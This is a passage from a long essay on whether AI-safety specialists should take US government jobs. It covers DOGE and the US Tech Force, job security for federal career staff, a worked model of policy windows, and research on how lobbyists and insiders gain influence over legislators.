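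DOGE's staff were young, but accounts of their technical skill conflicted. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down* recounts that WIRED identified six engineers aged 19 to 24 with no meaningful experience of government. Musk said that his team included some of the world's best software engineers, while technologists who resigned from DOGE said that many of his recruits were ideologues without the necessary skills, according to Shelton's *US: DOGE employees resign over destruction* (2025).

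Musk himself is a more serious problem for the premise. He had warned about the dangers of AI for a decade, helped found OpenAI partly because of them, and supported California's AI safety bill in 2024. He ran DOGE and the president listened to him, but he used DOGE to cut jobs and contracts. He also owned an AI company, xAI, which gave him commercial reasons to dislike some kinds of regulation. Briefing a 22-year-old engineer was unlikely to put AI safety on DOGE's agenda when Musk's own beliefs had not.

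The administration's views on AI were more settled than the argument assumed, but they could change. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In 2026, after DOGE had lost its central role, the administration expanded the testing of advanced models and forced Anthropic to take two of them offline for a time.

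Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), had already told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" (*Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025). Two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that its work continued, and the US DOGE Service insisted that nothing had changed. The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, gave an explanation that fits both accounts. He said DOGE was no longer centralised and its workers now reported to the leaders and technology chiefs of the agencies where they worked, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says*.

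Some contacts made in 2025 might still have been useful. WTOP News' *The true impact of the Trump administration's efforts* (2026) reports that several former DOGE leaders moved into permanent federal roles. But a friend who helps run an agency's computer systems offers far less than the direct access to the White House that made DOGE attractive.

Anyone who did join would also struggle to show what they had achieved. Musk aimed to save $2 trillion, and DOGE claimed about $215 billion, a figure that independent analysts questioned. A USA Today review found that about 30% of the contracts DOGE ended had already been paid in full (Mansfield, *More than a year after Elon Musk's departure, DOGE formally shuts down*). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress that he had no plans for a closing report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch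 for Congress, could not confirm that every DOGE employee had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*).

The sceptic's pretext theory explains some of this record, but it explains the choice of agencies better than the choice of people. Statecraft also described punishing political opponents as one of DOGE's goals, and noted that layoffs fell disproportionately on agencies seen as left-wing. But dismissing probationary staff in bulk is a clumsy way to remove a troublesome investigator, who may well have been in the job too long to be on probation. Trump also fired many inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, without needing DOGE as cover.

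### Access without a say over aims

Trump's order put the staff of the old US Digital Service in DOGE from its first day. The Obama administration had created their team in 2014, after the failed launch of the HealthCare.gov insurance website, to help agencies with critical technology. The staff had technical skill and knew the agencies.

None of this gave them influence over DOGE's purpose. Its new managers interviewed them again for their own jobs and laid off about 40 of them. On 25 February 2025, another 21 resigned, writing in a public letter, "we will not lend our expertise to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions". They cited security risks and the compromise of core government systems, according to Nextgov's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025).

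People well above them decided the aims. Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had named as Musk's co-leader, wanted DOGE to focus on cutting regulation, but he left almost immediately, partly because Musk's interest in spending cuts had prevailed. Vought believed that a president may refuse to spend money Congress has appropriated, and Statecraft traced the freezes on such money to him. It also found that Vought, not DOGE, was behind the effort to shut down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A newly hired engineer with an interest in AI had little hope of deciding what DOGE was for when even a co-leader could not.

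DOGE's staff did have plenty of access to databases. At the Social Security Administration, they sought records that included medical histories and bank details. A federal judge restricted their access in March 2025, but the Supreme Court let it resume in June while the case continued. The access exposed staff to litigation and gave them no more say over AI policy.

The General Services Administration had a similar team of technologists, called 18F, that helped other agencies build and buy software. The administration closed it on 1 March 2025 and told its staff that their work was not critical. A technologist who disliked DOGE's aims could no longer move there and wait for conditions to improve.

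Those who stayed in the US DOGE Service fared better than those who resigned might have predicted. In April 2026 the service had about 90 employees and was growing. Chase Ausley, one of its directors, told FedScoop that it was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies". In a talk covered by Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026), its acting administrator, Amy Gleason, listed online passport renewal and a new student aid form among its achievements. Some of those projects began before Trump took office. The administration has ended others, including Direct File, a free online system for filing taxes.

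By 2026, someone who had stayed would have been doing work much like the original job. The case for patience is therefore stronger here than the events of February 2025 suggested. But the unit changed after Musk left in May 2025, and there is no sign that its engineers persuaded him or anyone else to change it.

### The US Tech Force

The cuts left the government short of the technical workers DOGE was supposed to bring in. By June 2026, nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left under the Trump administration. New hires reduced the net loss to about 16,700, Federal News Network reported.

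Through the US Tech Force, OPM aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, most of them early in their careers, for two-year stints. The programme had ten recruits in early June 2026 and about 100 by the middle of that month, according to OPM's press secretary. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that it had about 500 by 18 November, half the initial goal. Those 500 recruits equal about 3% of the net loss, though one good engineer may be worth several of the people who left.

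LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests that Congress give agencies money specifically to hire Tech Force recruits, and that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) match people to agencies instead of letting agencies compete for the best candidates. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* reports that OPM has since told agencies to include AI and other technical posts in their fiscal 2027 staffing plans, and to draw at least a third of their outside hires from people early in their careers.

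The Tech Force is a better prospect for an AI specialist than DOGE was, mainly because recruits do an agency's ordinary work. That work depends on the placement. An engineer sent to NIST might test advanced models, while one sent to the Treasury might maintain payment systems for two years and never deal with AI policy.

The Tech Force also has ties that some specialists will dislike. Intelligence Community News' *OPM launches US Tech Force* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI among the first partner companies. OPM says firms that joined later will nominate their own employees for temporary government service and help former Tech Force members find private-sector jobs. Kupor has also toured campuses and conservative media to recruit for the government. He said he wanted more people like Edward Coristine, one of DOGE's youngest engineers, according to Talking Points Memo's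 *Trump Official Teams Up With Right-Wing Influencers*. Kupor's seat on the Super Intelligence Force gives his recruits at least a distant connection to the officials who now coordinate AI policy.

### Whether a weak state can govern AI

A stronger argument for reform is that a law on AI is useless if no agency can carry it out, and many agencies struggle with much simpler laws. This argument does not depend on DOGE or any other unit. Political scientists call the ability to carry out decisions "state capacity". If governing AI needs more state capacity than the government has, people worried about AI have a reason to help reform agencies, even where the immediate work has nothing to do with AI.

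Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, made the best-known recent case for this kind of reform in *Recoding America* (2023). She argues that politicians and senior officials concentrate on policy and treat carrying it out as less important. Lower-level officials, she says, turn flexible guidance into rigid requirements because breaking a rule endangers their careers more than building something that does not work. One of her examples is an online application for veterans' health care that opened only with particular versions of Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader.

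Pahlka's criticism of federal hiring applies directly to AI. In a passage quoted in *Dominic Cummings, An Underrated Precedent for DOGE*, she writes that, according to 2020 data, agencies relied entirely on résumé screening and applicants' ratings of themselves for 90% of competitively filled jobs. Human-resources staff draw up the list of candidates, and the manager who needs the engineer has little say. A newer method has experts in the field assess applicants, but after more than five years few agencies used it much. A personnel officer who has never trained a model can easily mistake an applicant who copied phrases from the advertisement for one who knows the work. CAISI can avoid some of these rules because it has direct-hire authority, but many agencies that will have to deal with AI cannot do so for every post.

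*The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, extends the argument to the government's own use of AI. It reports that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Forethought expects the gap between government and industry to widen and gives three reasons to close it. Officials may need AI tools to check whether new models are safe and to supervise AI agents. Agencies without expertise will depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee. And an agency that puts off using AI may adopt it during a crisis, with little time for testing.

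Forethought recommends better pay for technical staff, faster purchasing and proper funding for NIST. It also suggests standby teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow quickly under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. It concedes that government use of AI also has dangers. Whoever controls the systems might use them to subvert democratic decisions, agencies might deploy them unsafely, and rival countries might speed up their own programmes in response.

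Critics reply that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence. Officials who rely on AI systems every day may become less willing to restrict the companies that supply them. Hiring more engineers could also backfire, since people with technical expertise often favor rapid AI development more than the public does. Defenders answer that regulation needs both will and competence, and that companies would have even more power over a government with no experts of its own.

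Events in 2026 support both sides. CAISI already had capable staff when the White House stopped it from publishing its assessments, and another hundred engineers would not have prevented this. But once the administration forced Anthropic's models offline, it needed people who could judge whether the company had fixed the problem.

The critics are probably right that will has been scarcer than capacity. But will can appear within days, as it did in the Anthropic case, while a good testing team takes years to recruit. So even someone who thinks will is the bottleneck has a reason to build capacity in advance.

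It is a reason to build particular kinds of capacity, though. Better hiring rules, higher technical pay and secure computers for running tests all help an office that tests models. Online passport renewal is useful in itself but does very little to help anyone judge whether a new model could assist with a biological weapon. Much of what Forethought wants concerns AI in ordinary government work, where the benefit to safety is slower and less certain. A specialist who takes a general reform job to improve AI safety is relying on a long chain of effects.

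### Whom a reformed agency serves

People who agree that agencies work badly can still want opposite things from reform. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell, distinguishes two aims that are often both called "efficiency". DOGE's supporters mainly wanted officials to respond to the people at the top, and some of them hoped that AI would replace staff who resisted. Reformers like Pahlka want officials to have more freedom to meet needs they can see for themselves. They also want agencies to hear more from the public and to revise a programme's goals when experience shows they were wrong.

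In an AI testing office, the kind of reform DOGE's supporters wanted would make it easy to remove an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the president. The other kind of reform would protect her and let her publish, and she would be expected to change her tests when outside researchers found fault with them. Either reform could include faster hiring and better computers, so specialists cannot tell from the technical work alone which reform they are helping.

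However, Farrell is too quick to assume that officials would use their freedom for things that are "obviously the right things to do". Unlike the president, these officials are not elected, and an AI evaluator may be sincerely wrong about which risks deserve attention. The better defence of independence is that it makes mistakes easier to find, provided officials must publish their methods and answer to Congress and the courts. Tight control from the top would also discourage officials from becoming experts, if Gailmard and Patty are right about why they do so.

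Statecraft agrees that the two aims can overlap, and argues that agencies suffer more from burdensome procedures than from bad employees. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government* (2025), by data scientist Nathan Sanders and security specialist Bruce Schneier, describes what a better DOGE might have looked like. The Digital Service could have coordinated the thousands of uses of AI that agencies were already exploring, and each agency could have had to disclose publicly how its use followed a common set of principles. Sanders and Schneier blame DOGE's failure more on the aims of the people in charge than on the technology, and somebody who joined to improve the technology would not have changed those aims.

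### The data team in Downing Street

Britain tried something similar on a smaller scale. Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson from 2019 to 2020, advertised in early 2020 for "weirdos and misfits with odd skills" to work in government, and helped set up a data science team in Downing Street during the Covid pandemic. In an interview quoted in *Dominic Cummings, An Underrated Precedent for DOGE*, he later called the team extremely successful and "amazingly cheap", though he was judging a project he had helped create.

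The prime minister's office backed the team, as the president's office backed DOGE's staff, but the team's job was to supply analysis and it had no mandate to dismiss anyone. Cummings said he generally hired people through the normal civil service system, so that the service treated them as ordinary employees. The team outlasted both him and Johnson, and its director, Laura Gilbert, went on to lead the Incubator for AI, a government unit set up in 2023 to build AI tools for public services.

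Cummings said that most of the smartest recruits had left, some for Silicon Valley and others for universities, because the people with the most options did not want to stay in bad institutions and watch their projects close.

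## Why length of service matters

When specialists like Cummings' recruits leave, a government loses their technical skill. It usually also loses their knowledge of whose approval a document needs, which objections can stop it, and which of last year's failed proposals still have supporters. Their replacements have to learn all this themselves.

Sustained service means working on one subject inside government for several years without a break. It differs from seniority. Arvind Raman, the acting head of CAISI, was dean of engineering at Purdue before he joined the Commerce Department, and he outranks testers who have been in government longer. It also differs from a series of short tours, in which a specialist spends a year or two at an agency, returns to a university or think tank, and later comes back. Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, two of the people linked to the 2022 chip controls, had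 both worked in government before they went to CSET. Matheny had directed IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and Chhabra had served on President Obama's National Security Council staff.

### Policy windows

The first reason to stay is that learning how government works takes time. Kumar Garg, a former White House official who now advises donors on science projects, told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that people can reach the frontier of a technical subject quickly but take longer to learn how to get a provision into the annual defence bill. He uses the phrase "water on stone" for work that seems to go nowhere for years, until the official blocking it leaves.

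Chances to change policy also come irregularly. The political scientist John Kingdon called them policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He described three largely independent processes: conditions come to be seen as problems, specialists develop and revise proposals, and politics shifts through elections or changes in the public mood. A window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes it possible to advance a proposal. It closes when attention moves on or the people who cared about the issue leave. There is rarely time to write a good proposal from scratch, so the people who succeed tend to be those who already had one.

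If nobody can predict when the next policy window will open, a specialist who wants to use it should already hold the job and know how to do it. 80,000 Hours lists this as one of the two main advantages of working in government.

Kingdon's own findings weaken the argument somewhat. Some windows open on schedule, for example when a law is about to expire, and a specialist could time a short job for one. He also found that career officials seldom decided which subjects received attention. Presidents and their appointees had much more effect on that choice, while career officials had more influence over the options and how agencies carried out the resulting policy.

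The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits this division of labour. When it began, Chris Fall was only in his second month as CAISI's director, while some of his staff had been at the centre since 2024. Any influence CAISI had on the outcome came through their tests.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often windows open in AI policy. Suppose they open at random at an average rate of λ = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. An official spends her first year learning (L = 1) and can use any window that opens after that. If she stays for T years, her chance of catching at least one is

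P = 1 − e^(−λ(T − L))

A one-year fellow has no time left after learning, so the chance of catching at least one window is zero. Over two years the chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, and over five years it is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. The five-year official can expect to catch λ(T − L) = 2 windows.

Now suppose she might lose the post at any time, with a constant hazard of h = 0.3 a year. That works out at about a 26% chance of losing it within any one year. The probability that she still has the job after t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying the rate of windows by this probability, and adding up over the years when she could use one, gives the number she can expect to catch:

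E = λ(e^(−hL) − e^(−hT)) / h

For five years this is 0.5 × (0.741 − 0.223) / 0.3, or about 0.86.

| Planned stay | Chance of at least one window, secure post | Expected windows, secure post | Chance of at least one, with hazard | Expected windows, with hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 years | 39% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.32 |
| 5 years | 86% | 2 | 44% | 0.86 |
| 10 years | 99% | 4.5 | 46% | 1.15 |

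The case for long service depends partly on job security. If an official's post is secure, planning to stay for ten years instead of five adds 2.5 windows. If she faces the hazard of losing her job, it adds only about 0.3, because she will probably have lost the job before the extra years begin. Even if she planned never to leave, she could expect only 1.23 windows, fewer than a secure official can expect in five years.

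The effect of a break in service depends on how much the official forgets. Four continuous years give her three useful ones and a 78% chance of catching a window. If she serves two separate two-year tours instead, her chance is 75% if she needs only three months to catch up at the start of the second, but 63% if she needs a full year. Short tours therefore work well for people who keep up with their old colleagues, but badly for people whose old colleagues have all left by the time they return.

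The example assumes that windows and dismissals are unrelated, but an election can open a window and end an official's job in the same week. It also follows one person, while the government only needs someone competent in the post when a window opens. An office that hired one two-year fellow every January would always have a fellow past the first year, so it could use every window without anyone staying long. But its most experienced fellow would never have more than two years' experience, and would also have to train the newcomer.

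### Evidence on tenure and turnover

American career officials used to keep their jobs when presidents changed. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records for 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the politics of almost two million employees. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among career officials the difference was about 0.2 points, in the opposite direction. Career officials from the losing party did not fall behind on pay and were no more likely to be transferred out of Washington. However, more career senior executives than usual left in the last months of the Obama administration.

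A change of president added almost nothing to most career officials' hazard of leaving. But many of those who stayed then worked for a government they had not voted for, and Spenkuch and colleagues tested whether this harmed the work of procurement officers, who buy goods and services for agencies. Their data covered 15,187 officers and about 1.08 million contracts, none of them from the Defense Department. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party.

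When the president belonged to the other party, officers' cost overruns were higher by about 1% of a contract's initial value. The average overrun was 18.6%, so this was an increase of about 6%. The increase was concentrated in contracts worth more than $25,000, where the officer's effort probably matters more. The officers had not received heavier workloads or harder contracts. In a separate survey, federal employees reported less effort when the other party held the White House, so Spenkuch and colleagues suggest that morale explains the result.

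A specialist who stays through an administration they dislike may do slightly worse work. That loss seems small compared with the loss from replacing someone who knows the job, although party membership is a weak guide to a person's views on AI.

David Lewis tested the value of experience more directly in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), using the scores that George W. Bush's administration gave federal programmes for how well they were run. Programmes under career managers scored higher than those under political appointees. The career managers had spent longer in their posts and had more experience of the same bureau, and both were associated with better scores. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither was measurably related to the scores. This suggests that an impressive outside résumé may not replace time in an agency, but the evidence is only a correlation.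 Presidents may have sent appointees to the most troubled bureaus, and managers may have stayed longer because they did well.

Evidence from Brazil separates cause from effect better. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Where the party lost, the new one replaced more of the municipal staff, and test scores in town-run schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Scores in other local schools did not change, so the staff changes are a more likely cause than some wider difference between the towns.

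Turnover may do harm even when each replacement is as able as the person who left, because colleagues usually need time to learn to work together. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, by Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, found that more competent US federal bureaus had fewer delays, overruns and renegotiated contracts, and that cooperation within the office seemed to be a key reason. The paper did not study turnover.

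None of these studies is about AI evaluation. Together they make it likely that experience in an agency modestly improves the agency's work.

### Whether the jobs still last

Spenkuch and colleagues' records stop in 2019, and the career service has since become less secure. On 3 June 2026, President Trump moved nearly 8,000 career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. The government can dismiss people in these posts at will, and they cannot appeal. About 4,000 political appointees already served on those terms, so the order roughly tripled the number of at-will employees, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). Agencies had one week to reclassify the posts, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*.

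About 97% of the posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. They include programme managers, policy advisers and officials who write regulations. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that several involve AI or cybersecurity.

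Scott Kupor, OPM's director, defended the change by arguing that voters elect the president, so senior officials must be willing to carry out the president's directives. He said there would be no loyalty tests and that whistleblower protections would remain. The largest federal employees' union replied that people who can lose their jobs without a reason will be afraid to report waste or abuse. OPM had originally expected to move about 50,000 posts. The administration told reporters in June that it had no current plans to add more, but did not rule it out.

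A junior engineer who tests models is unlikely to hold one of these posts, but the order covers the kind of job a long career leads to, which is a problem for the case for long service. An official might spend ten years becoming a senior adviser on AI, then lose her protection with the promotion that finally gave her some influence.

The courts may still overturn the order. Federal law denies appeal rights to people in "policy-making" or similar posts, and the administration says this includes career officials. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June for a whistleblowers' group and an association of federal employees, argues that Congress meant to exclude only political appointees. The case was still open in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In a separate suit brought by unions, the government argued in 2025 that the challenge was premature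 because the policy might never affect anyone. That argument is much weaker now that there is a list of posts.

The administration has also dismissed some career officials by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. It argues that this power overrides the civil service laws. If the courts accepted this argument, no career official of any grade would be secure. Judge Jesse Furman rejected it in October 2026, ruling that such dismissals violate both civil service law and the separation of powers, Wagner reported. In December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026). Both rulings come from trial courts, so higher courts could still side with the president.

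New employees were the most exposed to dismissal in 2025. Soon after Trump took office, agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary workers, including the export-control staff who were let go during DOGE's cuts. In September 2025, Judge William Alsup found that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissals, but he did not order agencies to reinstate the workers. Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that the government has asked an appeals court to reverse that finding and argues that the workers are "simply out of luck".

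These dismissals damaged long service out of proportion to their number. In the worked example, an official catches nothing in her first year, so a government that dismisses her near the end of it has paid for her training and gained nothing from it. People who have seen this may also hesitate to leave a secure job for a probationary one.

Litigation has sometimes worked much better. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including the Commerce Department, received layoff notices. A judge blocked the layoffs, and employees who had already lost their jobs got them back. A September 2026 settlement requires the administration to withdraw the guidance that authorised layoffs during shutdowns, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*.

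Career officials are now probably safest after they finish probation and before they reach a senior policy post. Many technical specialists could spend several useful years at that stage, though the post CAISI advertised lasts at most four years without a new competition. In the worked example, an official with four secure years would have a 78% chance of being in post when a window opens.

CAISI's directors have had no such security. Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026 because of his ties to Anthropic. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says he left less than a week after taking office. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, instead reports that he was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose Fall as director. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason.

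A director who expects to leave within months has little reason to start work that takes years, and officials elsewhere have little reason to build a relationship with them. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of cybersecurity flaws across agencies. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was named as a participant but CAISI was not. Turnover among CAISI's directors may have contributed to the omission, but the White House had been at odds with CAISI over publication since May, which explains it at least as well.

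Job security alone would not keep specialists on one subject. British civil servants have more job security than American ones. But the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found in *Moving On* (2019) that many of them change posts too quickly to build expertise, partly because moving is the easiest way to get a pay rise.

### The case for tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants specialists to come into government for a limited time. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he told the House science committee in July 2026 that CAISI should be able to "recruit high-talented people to come for tours of duty". He reasoned that people who can test advanced models can easily earn more in industry, so the government struggles to hire them at all. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee,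 has a bill that would establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year, though he thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. More money might persuade some specialists to stay longer, but the government is unlikely to match what AI companies pay.

The speed of AI progress is a second reason for short tours. Someone who learned to test chatbots in 2023 now has to test agents that use computers and act on their own, and she may have fallen behind people who spent those years building them. To include this in the worked example, suppose the value of her outside skills decays at a rate of 0.3 a year. The decay enters the formula just as the hazard did, so the two windows that a secure official catches in five years are together worth only 0.86 of a window used by someone with fresh skills.

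Suppose also that the office can immediately replace anyone who leaves with a specialist whose skills are current. Two-year stays then yield 0.16 of a window per year of service, three-year stays 0.19, and five-year stays 0.17. The best length is a little over three years. Without the decay, longer stays would always be better.

Those figures overstate the yield of short tours, because CAISI cannot fill vacancies at once and each one would lower the yield. Technical skills may also stay current longer in a testing office than elsewhere in government. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes that the centre examines unreleased models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so an evaluator there may see more of the newest systems than a university researcher does. A policy adviser who left research five years ago has no such advantage, but her knowledge of how to get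 a rule through three agencies will lose value slowly. Short tours therefore make most sense for technical work, in an office where other people stay long enough to know the procedures.

Emergency secondments bring specialists into government only once an opportunity to act has arisen. Britain did something like this in May 2020, when it appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, to lead its Vaccine Taskforce. She stayed for about seven months, during which the government secured early supplies of several vaccines. She had current knowledge of the industry and could rely on officials who knew how the government buys things.

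An AI emergency might not leave enough time to get new people security clearances, which 80,000 Hours warns can take many months. Only 19 days passed between the threat of export controls on Anthropic and the return of its models. Forethought's proposed standby teams could help in such a crisis only if their members already had clearances and signed agreements. Officials who left recently would be the easiest to recruit, because agencies can often reinstate a clearance within two years of its holder leaving, and these officials would need less time to learn how the office works.

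## Relationships with legislators and officials

People who recommend government work often count the relationships formed there among its main benefits. For example, someone who spent three years at the Commerce Department may know which committee staffer drafts the AI bills, and the staffer may remember that this person's information has usually been right.

Legislators need specialists' help because a member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff to cover every subject that Congress deals with, as well as voters' problems with their pensions and passports. A specialist can draft questions for a hearing, supply facts that will survive an opponent's scrutiny, and warn the office early about problems, for example that a bill's definition of an advanced model will soon be out of date. In return, the specialist gets a chance to make their case, ideally before the member has taken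 a public position.

How much a specialist can offer depends on the post. A fellow in a senator's office can supply all of this help, but a CAISI scientist's contact with Congress normally goes through the agency's legislative affairs staff. Federal law also restricts using public money to lobby Congress, although officials may answer a member's questions and request legislation through official channels. A scientist who passed a company's confidential test results to a friendly staffer could do real damage, because companies let CAISI test their models voluntarily and could stop.

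### Help for allies

Political scientists long struggled to explain why lobbyists spent most of their time with legislators who already agreed with them. If lobbyists were buying votes or changing minds, they should have concentrated on the undecided. Their contributions also seemed too small to buy votes. One study found that farm groups increased theirs by only about $180 around the votes on the 1985 farm bill.

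Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbying mostly consists of doing part of a legislator's work for her. A legislator who wants to do more than vote has to put in effort, by writing amendments or finding supporters. Her office has too little time and information for all the issues she cares about, and she cares about some more than others. In their account, a lobbyist specialises in one or two issues and can help her get further on one they share, without changing her mind about anything. She is therefore pursuing her own aims, though she may look like an agent of the lobbyist's group.

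The choice of legislator matters because an office may spend the time a specialist saves it on issues other than AI. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and gives a tenth of whatever time it has to AI. A specialist spends ten hours writing a speech on AI that the member had already planned to give, which saves her staff ten hours. One of those hours goes to AI and the other nine go to other issues. In an office that gives AI six-tenths of its time, six of the ten hours would go to AI.

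The specialist does better by offering help that the office has to match. Suppose the specialist works one hour on AI for each hour that the member's staff spend on it, for example by drafting an amendment with them. If the first office still puts in ten hours, it gets 20 hours of work on AI, and none of the specialist's time is diverted to other subjects. Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying is closer to this arrangement. An enthusiastic member may take staff off other work to use the offer.

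The theory implies that lobbyists should help their strongest allies most, especially effective ones such as committee chairs and leaders of the majority party. They should leave opponents alone, because they cannot take staff hours away from an opponent's office, and seldom help undecided legislators, who might waste the help. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion only when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is coming and its outcome is in doubt. They argue that these conditions seldom occur together, because committees and negotiators settle much of a bill out of public view.

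According to the theory, think tanks that give nothing to campaigns still get meetings because they save their allies work, so specialists without money or voters behind them can get access too. The theory also suggests that years of useful briefings are more likely to help AI safety's existing supporters get more done than to win over its opponents. It may fit AI less well than older subjects, though, because it assumes that lobbyists can tell who their allies are. Many legislators have not yet had to take a firm position on advanced AI, so there may be more room for persuasion than there is on farm subsidies.

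Hall and Deardorff also identify a harm to democracy that involves no dishonesty. Groups that can afford specialists get more of legislators' effort than groups that cannot, even if every legislator works only on causes she sincerely supports.

### Contacts and expertise

It is hard to tell whether people listen to a former insider for their knowledge or their contacts. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two by examining how lobbyists' revenue changed when a member of Congress they had once worked for left office. A lobbyist knows as much about health policy the day after a senator retires as the day before, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost contact.

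Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used lobbying firms' reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare former aides whose old employer had left office with those whose old employer, from the same party and chamber, was still in office. When a senator left, revenue from the contracts a former aide worked on fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. The fall came within six months, and three years later revenue was still about 20% lower. Losses were larger where the senator had sat on the Finance Committee (36%) or the Appropriations Committee (31%). The study found no significant loss for members who had sat on none of the main committees that control taxes and spending.

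The Senate result rests on only 88 affected lobbyists, but it is persuasive because their revenue was not already falling before the senators left. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues regard it as evidence against theories that explain lobbying purely by expertise, and they count the subsidy theory among the theories that leave little room for contacts. The result may conflict with the subsidy theory less than they suggest, because a former aide who knows how an office works can offer it more useful help, and the office is more likely to accept.

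The study measures what clients pay for, which may differ from what changes a law, and a salaried official has no clients. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also suggest that former agency staff may depend more on expertise than former congressional aides do. The finding that applies best to officials is that a contact can lose its value quickly. If an official has spent years earning the trust of one Republican committee chair, that trust will count for much less in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees. Knowing the staff of both parties offers some protection against this.

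In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi studied about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had contributed to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work each year, by value, concerned one issue.

Lobbyists tended to follow their contacts to new subjects. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to take up defence. This counts against the view that lobbyists mainly sell knowledge of a subject, since few people are expert in both. But expertise did affect which lobbyists politicians dealt with. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, specialists were more likely than the others to come from the opposing party.

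Clients paid extra for both contacts and expertise, but the premium for contacts was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when that party was in power, but specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their issue. Generalists moved in to share the work. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that contacts may be valuable because a politician trusts the lobbyist. They quote John Boehner, a Republican who later became Speaker of the House, who wrote in 2006 that without long-standing relationships, members could not tell which of the lobbyists visiting their offices were honest.

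The finding about specialists is the most encouraging one for a career official, who has to be useful to both parties. However, the study counted people as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Someone who had lobbied only on telecommunications for five years would qualify, even without knowing how a phone network works. The study therefore cannot show how much legislators value the kind of technical knowledge that an AI evaluator has.

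### Whether decision-makers act on research

Neither lobbying study shows that good information changes policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly with Brazilian local governments.

In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then use lottery tickets to buy the results of a real study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and moved them further when the study was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

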